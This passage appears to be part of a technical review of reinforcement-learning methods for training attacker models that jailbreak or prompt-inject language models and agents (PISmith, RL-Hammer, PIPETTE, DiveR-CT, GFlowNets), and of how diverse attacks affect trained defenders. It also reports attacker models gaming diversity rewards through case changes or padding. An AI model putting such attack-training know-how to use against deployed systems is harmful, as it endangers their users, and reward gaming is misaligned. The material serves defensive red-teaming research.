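where r̄ is the average reward. If one of 15 attacks succeeds, its advantage rises from 3.74 to about 16.7. The attacker can then learn from a rare success, but the multiplier probably also strengthens the feedback that makes later attacks resemble the first ones that worked.

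The table shows how often a single attack succeeded with and without each component, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Entropy bonus | Extra weight on rare successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 9% |
| Yes | No | 57% |
| Yes | Yes | 87% |

This is the strongest evidence that an entropy bonus can help a red-team model. When rare successes were given extra weight, adding the bonus raised the success rate from 9% to 87%. The effect of the bonus alone is less certain. Success rose from 5% with neither component to 57% with only the bonus, but the attacker with neither also kept the ordinary KL penalty, so removing that penalty may explain part of the increase.

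But the ablation measures only success. Yin and colleagues did not count the strategies, and their instructions for these benchmarks already told the attacker to use a particular kind of pretext. The bonus may therefore have helped the attacker find an effective version of an approach it was given. The results support the claim that an attacker with too little randomness can fail to find anything, but they do not show that more randomness leads to more kinds of attack.

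The ordinary GRPO attacker shows one indirect sign of repetition. Its success rate was 5% with one attempt and 13% with ten. If the attempts were independent and the cases equally difficult, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 40% of the time, so its attempts may have been very similar. But differences in difficulty between cases could produce the same pattern. This comparison can't show how varied PISmith's attacks were, because PISmith succeeded at least once in ten attempts on nearly every case.

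PISmith's success rate also rose from 87% to 99% when Yin and colleagues trained it on 300 examples from three datasets instead of 100 from one. The gain may come from the greater number of examples or from their greater variety.

### PIPETTE's comparison of attackers and defenders

Finding more strategies helps a tester only if the strategies succeed and exploit different weaknesses. If one repair blocks two strategies, knowing the second adds little. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) studied this by testing the defenders that resulted from different sets of attacks.

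The researchers ran PISmith and another red-teaming method, RL-Hammer, against two AI agents, one based on Qwen3-4B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had 560 cases, each pairing a user's task with a task that the attacker wanted the agent to do instead. They trained each method for 250 steps and kept every successful attack.

On the Qwen agent, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the training cases at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and collected 4,282. The gap was smaller on the Llama agent, where PISmith compromised 27.32% and collected 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer compromised 25.18% and collected 1,671.

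He and colleagues then used each collection to train the agents to resist attacks. They tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded an agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's, and supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no attack. They tested the trained agents on 40 new cases with three attack methods not used in training. One method used prewritten attacks, and the other two searched for an attack that worked, making up to about 250 attempts per case. The worst-case attack success rate is the highest success rate among the three methods.

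The table gives this rate and the share of ordinary tasks that each defender completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defender and training method | Worst case, RL-Hammer data | Worst case, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks, RL-Hammer data | Ordinary tasks, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
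| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |

PISmith found more successful attacks on both agents, but the defenders trained on those attacks were easier to attack in three of the four settings. PISmith's attacks produced a better defender only when the Qwen agent was trained with supervised fine-tuning.

He and colleagues suggest that PISmith compromised more cases by applying a few strategies more widely. They tested this with the Explainability Score, which measures how well a dictionary of strategies accounts for attacks from an outside method. After every 25 training steps, they built a new dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and scored it. The score should have risen if a red-teamer kept finding relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on the Qwen agent and 0.35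 on the Llama agent. PISmith's stopped rising or drifted down after the first two dictionaries.

### How much the comparison establishes

The gaps between defenders are mostly too small to interpret. With 40 cases, one additional successful attack changes the rate by 2.5 points. In the order of the table, PISmith's data led to eight more, one more, two more and one fewer successful attacks. The largest gap is 20 points, for the Qwen agent after reinforcement learning. If its two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so even this gap is less than two standard errors.

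The researchers also chose the 40 cases from those where prewritten attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen agent. This makes the test harder, so the rates don't estimate how often the defenders would fail on ordinary cases.

Differences in caution or competence may explain part of the largest gap, because an agent that completes fewer ordinary tasks may also carry out fewer of the attacker's. The Qwen agent completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before this training, 54.6% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 60.8% after training on PISmith's. The difference of about six points between the two trained agents seems too small to account for a 20-point difference in attack success, but it makes them harder to compare. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the Llama agent's completion rate from 40.2% to about 16%, so some of its resistance may come from completing few tasks of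 any kind.

The Explainability Scores support the claim that both red-teamers had narrow strategies, but because both stagnated, stagnation alone can't explain why one produced a worse defender. The scores are also less precise than they look. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters wrote the explanations, and a larger model graded them. The grading instructions call for a rating of 2 out of 5 when the known strategies account for 30% to 75% of an attack's components, and a lower rating if an essential component is missing. A collection could therefore explain much more of the outside attacks without scoring higher.

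He and colleagues also point out that PISmith reduces its entropy bonus as soon as the attacker finds something that works. This probably matters on the Qwen agent, but it explains the results on the Llama agent less well. PISmith wrote 16,000 attacks in each run. If its collections contain every success, about 45% of its attacks succeeded against the Qwen agent and 11% against the Llama agent. Under PISmith's default settings, an average reward of 0.11 gives the bonus a weight of about 0.008, close to its maximum, yet the score stagnated there too. (The entropy cap may have switched the bonus off for part of the run.)

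The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. PISmith puts extra weight on rare successes, and it wrote 16 attacks per case at each step, while RL-Hammer wrote 32. He and colleagues propose a red-teamer that keeps an adaptive entropy bonus and adds a reward for covering new strategies. Its score later reached about 0.60 on the Qwen agent and 0.77 on the Llama agent, so an entropy bonus doesn't rule out wider coverage. Because the paper compares its own method with these rivals, an independent replication would be especially useful. He and colleagues say they have not established that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defenders.

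A direct test would be to train two attackers that differ only in the entropy bonus, take the same number of successful attacks from each, and train a defender on each set. None of these studies did this. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied only the bonus but did not train a defender against each attacker, and Yin and colleagues measured their components' effects only on the attacker.

### Whether a stronger attacker is enough

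The attacker's success rate matters too, even if wider coverage helps a defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one defender against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and another against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The table shows how often attacks from three standard collections succeeded against each defender.

| Test collection | Trained against the 7B attacker | Trained against the 14B attacker |
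|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 25.7% | 24.0% |

The larger attacker produced the more robust defender on all three, although each figure comes from a single training run. Part of the improvement may come from greater caution. The more robust defender answered 88.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak that resembled harmful ones, compared with 95.6% for the other.

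An attacker also needs to be reasonably capable when joint training begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues usually trained the attacker alone before training it with the defender. When they skipped this stage, WildJailbreak attacks on the defender succeeded 32.1% of the time on average over three runs, up from 21.8%. The runs without this stage had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers suggest that a defender facing a weak attacker learns little because it can already deflect most of the attacks.

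The larger attacker helped least on Do-Anything-Now, whose jailbreak prompts are unlike the attacks in training. This is consistent with the argument that coverage matters, but a 1.7-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence.

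## Rewards for novelty, and what entropy and temperature still contribute

An entropy bonus depends only on how likely the attacker is to write a prompt now, and a higher temperature changes only the current probabilities. Neither uses a record of past attacks, so a prompt the attacker has written ten thousand times gets the same bonus as an equally likely one it has never written. Hong and colleagues distinguish these methods from those with memory, such as novelty rewards, which compare each new attack with earlier ones and reward it less if it resembles them.

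### How repetition lowers the reward

Hong and colleagues add two novelty rewards to the objective, each with its own weight. The first concerns wording:

B_wording(x) = − Σ_n SelfBLEU(x, n)

The references for self-BLEU are all the prompts that the attacker has written so far in training, and the sum runs over several n-gram lengths. The second concerns meaning:

B_meaning(x) = − Σ_x′ cos(x, x′)

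where x′ runs over the same record of earlier prompts.

Suppose the record holds nine attacks, and a new attack A has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to each. A's self-BLEU is 0.3 at each of four n-gram lengths. The attacker writes A half the time. The table shows the rewards for A as copies of it are added to the record, before the novelty weights are applied.

| Copies of A in the record | Entropy bonus | Wording reward | Meaning reward |
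|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69λ | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.69λ | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 0.69λ | −4.0 | −11.8 |

The wording reward falls to its minimum after one copy, because every n-gram in A now has a match. The meaning reward keeps falling. After ten copies, an attack with a similarity of 0.2 to everything in the record would have a meaning reward of −3.8, eight points higher than A's. The entropy bonus doesn't change unless A's probability does.

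With a reward for novelty, repeating one successful prompt is no longer optimal. The attacker could have very low entropy at any one moment and still write thousands of different attacks over the course of training, because it switches to new attacks as the reward for old ones falls.

Novelty rewards sometimes also help the attacker succeed. When Hong and colleagues attacked two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty method produced more varied attacks and drew more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning. They suggest that exploration mattered more in this task because effective prompts were harder to find. The method also found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model with safety training, although some of those classifications look wrong.

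They also tested a reward for variety in the target's replies, which produced less varied attacks than the novelty rewards did. An attacker can earn that reward with prompts it has already used, as long as the replies differ.

### When the record grows long

The sum in the meaning reward grows with the record, so after 100,000 attacks it would be much larger than a success reward of 1. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same reward as an average over the record, which limits its size, but each new attack changes the average less than the one before.

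The table shows the effect of writing the same attack 100 times, if its average similarity to the record starts at 0.2.

| Attacks already in the record | Average similarity after 100 copies |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 |
| 10,000 | 0.208 |
| 100,000 | 0.201 |

When the record of past attacks is long, the attacker loses almost no reward by repeating itself, especially with an unusual attack. Suppose one attack has an average similarity of 0.1 to a record of 100,000 attacks, while more typical attacks have an average similarity of 0.2 to the record and a similarity of 0.1 to the unusual attack. The attacker could write the unusual attack about 11,000 times before a new, typical attack earned as much. Zhao and colleagues saw this tendency when they plotted the attacks' embeddings. With the averaged reward, the attacks moved mostly in one direction instead of spreading out.

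They solve this by averaging over only the 16 earlier attacks most similar to the new one. Sixteen copies are then enough to raise the average similarity to 1, however long the record is. The wording reward does not need this change, because BLEU already uses the closest match to each n-gram.

In their ablation, averaging over the whole record gave the largest average distance between attacks (0.411, against 0.391 with 16 neighbours), which was the quantity the reward measured, but did worse on the other three diversity measures.

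### Rewarding varied failures

A novelty reward can also pay for attacks that are new but do not work. Suppose the attacker's usual attack succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.1 for novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. An untried kind of attack succeeds 5% of the time and scores 0.9. If the tester adds novelty to the success reward with weight w, the expected rewards are

usual attack: 0.80 + 0.1w

new attack: 0.05 + 0.9w

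The usual attack earns more until w reaches about 0.94. Against a stronger target, where the usual attack succeeds only 10% of the time, the new attack earns more once w exceeds 0.06. The same weight can therefore encourage a little exploration against a weak target but make an attacker ignore success against a strong one.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning and may depend on the model and task, although they used the same ones throughout. When Zhao and colleagues ran the method with its default weights against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, its success rate fell sharply. In another comparison by Beutel and colleagues, its success rate averaged 69% over three runs, with a spread of 42 percentage points.

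Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards instead of adding them, so a failed attack earns little however new it is. In the example, the usual attack would earn 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the new one 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. This protects the success rate but rewards the attacker less for practising a new strategy that does not work yet. The new attack earns more only when the usual attack's novelty falls below about 0.056.

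### Success as a constraint

DiveR-CT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, reverses the roles of success and novelty. The attacker maximises novelty, together with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, on condition that the judge's average score stays above a threshold d:

maximise over π: E[ N(x) ], subject to E[ r(x) ] ≥ d

Here N(x) stands for all the terms other than success, and r(x) is the probability of an unsafe reply according to the judge. Training turns the condition into a reward whose weight μ changes:

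N(x) + μ · ( r(x) − d )

μ rises when the average score is below d, which makes success count for more, and falls towards zero when the average is above d. The tester chooses a success rate instead of guessing the weight that will produce it. A second constraint of the same kind limits gibberish.

The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Hong and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the success weight in Hong and colleagues' method to obtain similar success rates. The target was a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. The last column gives the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct texts a set contains. In all three diversity columns, higher values mean more variety.

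| Method | Attack success rate | Wording diversity | Embedding distance | Vendi score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Hong and colleagues, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
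| Hong and colleagues, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, d = 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Both novelty methods produced far more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning at nearly the same success rate. DiveR-CT's advantage over the older method is smaller, and its lead in average embedding distance at the highest success rate is within the spread between runs. Some of the advantage comes from the nearest-neighbour reward. When Zhao and colleagues added that reward to the older method, its Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at success rates of 44% to 48%, closing a little under half the gap with DiveR-CT.

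Zhao and colleagues argue that a tester should value an attack that scores 0.83 as much as one that scores 0.96, since the difference may only reflect the classifier's confidence. Their constraint only approximates this. While μ is positive, the higher-scoring attack still receives 0.13μ more reward. The constraint also applies to the average score, so an attacker can meet a threshold of 0.7 by succeeding completely 70% of the time and failing completely the rest. The success rates in the table closely follow the thresholds, which is consistent with this.

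The study also tested whether varied attacks help a defender. The researchers trained the target to refuse successful attacks from each method, mixed in the same proportion with ordinary instructions. Targets trained on DiveR-CT's attacks best resisted three outside collections of attacks, followed by those trained on attacks from Hong and colleagues' method and then from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each result covers three training runs. The amount of attack data was the same for each method, so this is better evidence for the value of variety than a comparison between collections of different sizes, but the target was a very small model.

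### Generated goals and sequences of attacks

Beutel and colleagues try to provide some of the variety before the attacker writes anything. A language model generates a large set of goals, each with a question that a judge can use to check whether an attack achieved the goal. The attacker receives a goal and an example attack, and it gets a higher reward if its attack stays fairly close to the example. Since the examples differ, this discourages the attacker from using one text for every goal.

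A tester can produce variety this way even if the attacker always writes the same prompt for the same instruction, though getting the attacker to follow the instructions is difficult. If it does follow them, and they name 20 different strategies equally often, its attacks have 4.3 bits of strategy entropy in total.

The second part of the method is a sequence of attacks on each goal. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, then writes another. From the second attempt on, its diversity reward is

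R_div = 1 − max over t of sim( p_t, p_new )

where p_t is an earlier attack in the sequence and p_new is the latest. Taking the maximum means that a single close match is enough to remove the reward. The maximum tends to rise as the sequence gets longer, so the researchers normalise the reward for the number of earlier attacks.

Attacks with the same goal resemble one another because they share a subject. To compare their tactics, Beutel and colleagues remove the directions that the example attacks span from each attack's embedding. Suppose two attacks have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), where the first number represents the goal. Their cosine similarity is 0.64. Without the first number it is zero, so the second attack gets the full reward for using a different tactic. If the example attacks also share a style, this step removes that style too.

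They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with three training runs for each trained attacker.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
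| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals and sequences | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, sequences and style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The generated goals and examples alone made the attacks more varied than those from Hong and colleagues' method, without any comparison with past attacks. Sequences and the style reward made the attacks more varied still, but somewhat less successful. The researchers also read the attacks from Hong and colleagues' method and found them fairly uniform despite their diversity scores.

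Their own method failed in another way, because the attackers learned to trigger a general safety classifier and mostly ignored the instructions. The success rates in the table count any reply that this classifier flagged. When the judge was used to check whether the attack had achieved its particular goal, the rate was 15% for the attacker with generated goals alone and 3% for those that also used sequences. In a separate test on prompt injection, where success depended only on achieving the specific goal, average success rates were between 32% and 42%.

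The reward also does not compare attacks across goals. In training, each sequence has five attacks on one goal, so an attacker that used the same five tactics in the same order on every goal would earn as much as one that invented new tactics each time.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, take another approach. Instead of finding the attack with the highest reward, training aims to make the probability of each attack proportional to its reward:

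π(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards over all possible attacks. If a thousand attacks have a reward of 1, each should appear equally often. If one has a reward of 1.04, it should appear 4% more often than the others, whereas an attacker that maximises reward would write only that one. A common way to train a GFlowNet is to minimise

( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

for sampled attacks, while also learning Z. If a successful attack is already more common than its reward justifies, this lowers its probability. GRPO could continue to reinforce it.

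Lee and colleagues trained an attacker of this kind in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*. Zhao and colleagues object that the approach depended on a starting collection of 3,003 harmful prompts and gave the attacker no incentive to search for kinds of attack it had not yet found. The target distribution includes those attacks, but the attacker has to sample them before it can learn their reward. The objection is reasonable, though Zhao and colleagues did not include a GFlowNet attacker in their main comparison.

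A GFlowNet's target distribution is also the ideal policy under an entropy bonus. Setting the KL penalty to zero, the weight of the bonus to 1 and the reward to log R(x) in the earlier formula gives π(x) proportional to R(x). GFlowNets may reach this distribution more reliably than ordinary training with a bonus does, but the distribution has the same bias towards strategies with many wordings.

### Superficial changes that earn a diversity reward

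Most of these rewards compare whole texts, so an attacker can earn them without changing its strategy, as RL-Hammer did by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

Training is likely to favour such changes because they earn the reward easily, while a new strategy may take many failed attempts to earn as much. If the comparison is case-sensitive, putting a lower-case sentence in capitals removes every n-gram it shares with the original, and the attack will often work as well as before. A length penalty, such as the one Beutel and colleagues use, limits padding but does not prevent changes of case or the use of synonyms.

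The choice of comparison texts can also cause problems. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the 2026 study in which more successful attackers also tended to be more varied, tested a penalty for similarity to a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. Because the set never changes, the penalty doesn't compare new attacks with earlier ones from training. An attacker could find one prompt far from the set and repeat it indefinitely without losing any reward.

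In one configuration, the penalty slightly lowered success on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals, and the successful attacks were more varied than those of the untrained model. In other runs, training became unstable and collapsed, producing very poor attackers. The researchers had expected the penalty to make the attacks more creative, but they could not identify any additional features when they read the attacks.

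### Paying for new strategies

He and colleagues designed PIPETTE's coverage reward to ignore changes of wording. It uses the Explainability Score, which estimates how well a dictionary of known strategies accounts for an attack:

coverage reward = success × ( 1 − Explainability Score )

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack gets no reward for being new. A successful paraphrase of a known attack should also get almost no reward, because the dictionary already explains it.

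PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary, which serves as its memory, every 25 training steps. It keeps the earlier strategy descriptions and adds those from successful attacks with a score below 0.5. The attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it if the dictionary never changed, or return to old strategies if the dictionary contained only recent ones. Leaving out attacks that the dictionary already explains keeps common strategies from crowding out rare ones.

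PIPETTE computes a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, then adds them with weights of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. Suppose three of six attacks fail, two succeed with known strategies, and one succeeds with a strategy that has an Explainability Score of 0.25. The advantages below omit a small reward for correct formatting and a final rescaling.

| Attack | Success reward only | With the coverage reward |
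|---|---|---|
| Success with a new strategy | +1.00 | +2.12 |
| Success with a known strategy | +1.00 | +0.78 |
| Failure | −1.00 | −1.22 |

If all six attacks had succeeded, ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from the group. With the coverage reward, the new strategy would still get an advantage of +1.12 and each familiar one −0.22, so training would move away from repetition even when every attack works.

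Computing the advantages separately also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If only one attack in the group has a coverage reward above zero, its advantage is the same whether that reward is 0.75 or 0.25. So if the grader rates a familiar attack one point too low on its five-point scale, training can reinforce that attack as strongly as a new strategy. Such mistakes may be common, since nobody has checked the grader against human labels.

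PIPETTE compromised 70.5% of the training cases on the Qwen agent and 41.1% on the Llama agent, more than either PISmith or RL-Hammer, and its attacks also produced the most robust defenders. The coverage reward may not explain all of this advantage, because PIPETTE also attacked more cases at each step: 12, compared with four for the other methods, according to the settings that He and colleagues report. Over 250 steps, each of the 560 cases was attacked about five times by PIPETTE and about twice by the others. Attacking each case more often could raise the number compromised even without a new reward. He and colleagues did not report results for PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, which would have separated the two effects.

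### Why novelty rewards still need randomness

A novelty reward can lower the value of a prompt the attacker repeats, but training still needs samples of better prompts. Suppose an attacker writes the same prompt 99% of the time. About 85% of groups of 16 will contain only that prompt. If the record of past attacks changes only between batches, every attack in such a group has the same novelty reward, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The penalty for repetition has no effect on these groups, however large it is.

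Even when an alternative appears, training changes a near-certain choice slowly. Discouraging a token with a probability of 0.99 changes its score only a fiftieth as much as discouraging one with a probability of 0.5. An entropy bonus can help by keeping the attacker from becoming so predictable. It may matter less once a novelty reward is working, because lowering the value of common attacks also tends to spread the probability out.

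Hong and colleagues use an entropy bonus alongside their novelty rewards so that the attacker can move away from the reference model, while the novelty rewards direct it towards attacks it has not tried. DiveR-CT keeps the same bonus, and PIPETTE keeps the adaptive entropy control from PISmith. All the methods that train with reinforcement learning also sample their attacks, so temperature affects what they discover.

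An attacker with memory may need less randomness after training. Beutel and colleagues ran their prompt-injection tests at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token. Attackers trained on single attempts mostly repeated the same attack, even when the instructions asked for something different. Those trained on sequences of attempts varied their attacks, because each new attempt followed a different history. Training had still relied on sampling to teach them to use that history.

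There is little evidence on how much the entropy bonus adds once a method rewards novelty. In the ablation by Hong and colleagues, the full combination did best on variety, but the experiment used only GPT-2 and ten-token attacks. In the ablations reported alongside their main results, Zhao and colleagues change the gibberish penalty and the number of neighbours but keep the entropy bonus. PIPETTE's ablation covers only the defender. How much entropy control contributes for a large attacker with a strategy-based reward therefore remains unmeasured. A direct test would be to train PIPETTE's attacker with and without entropy control and compare how many working strategies each version finds.
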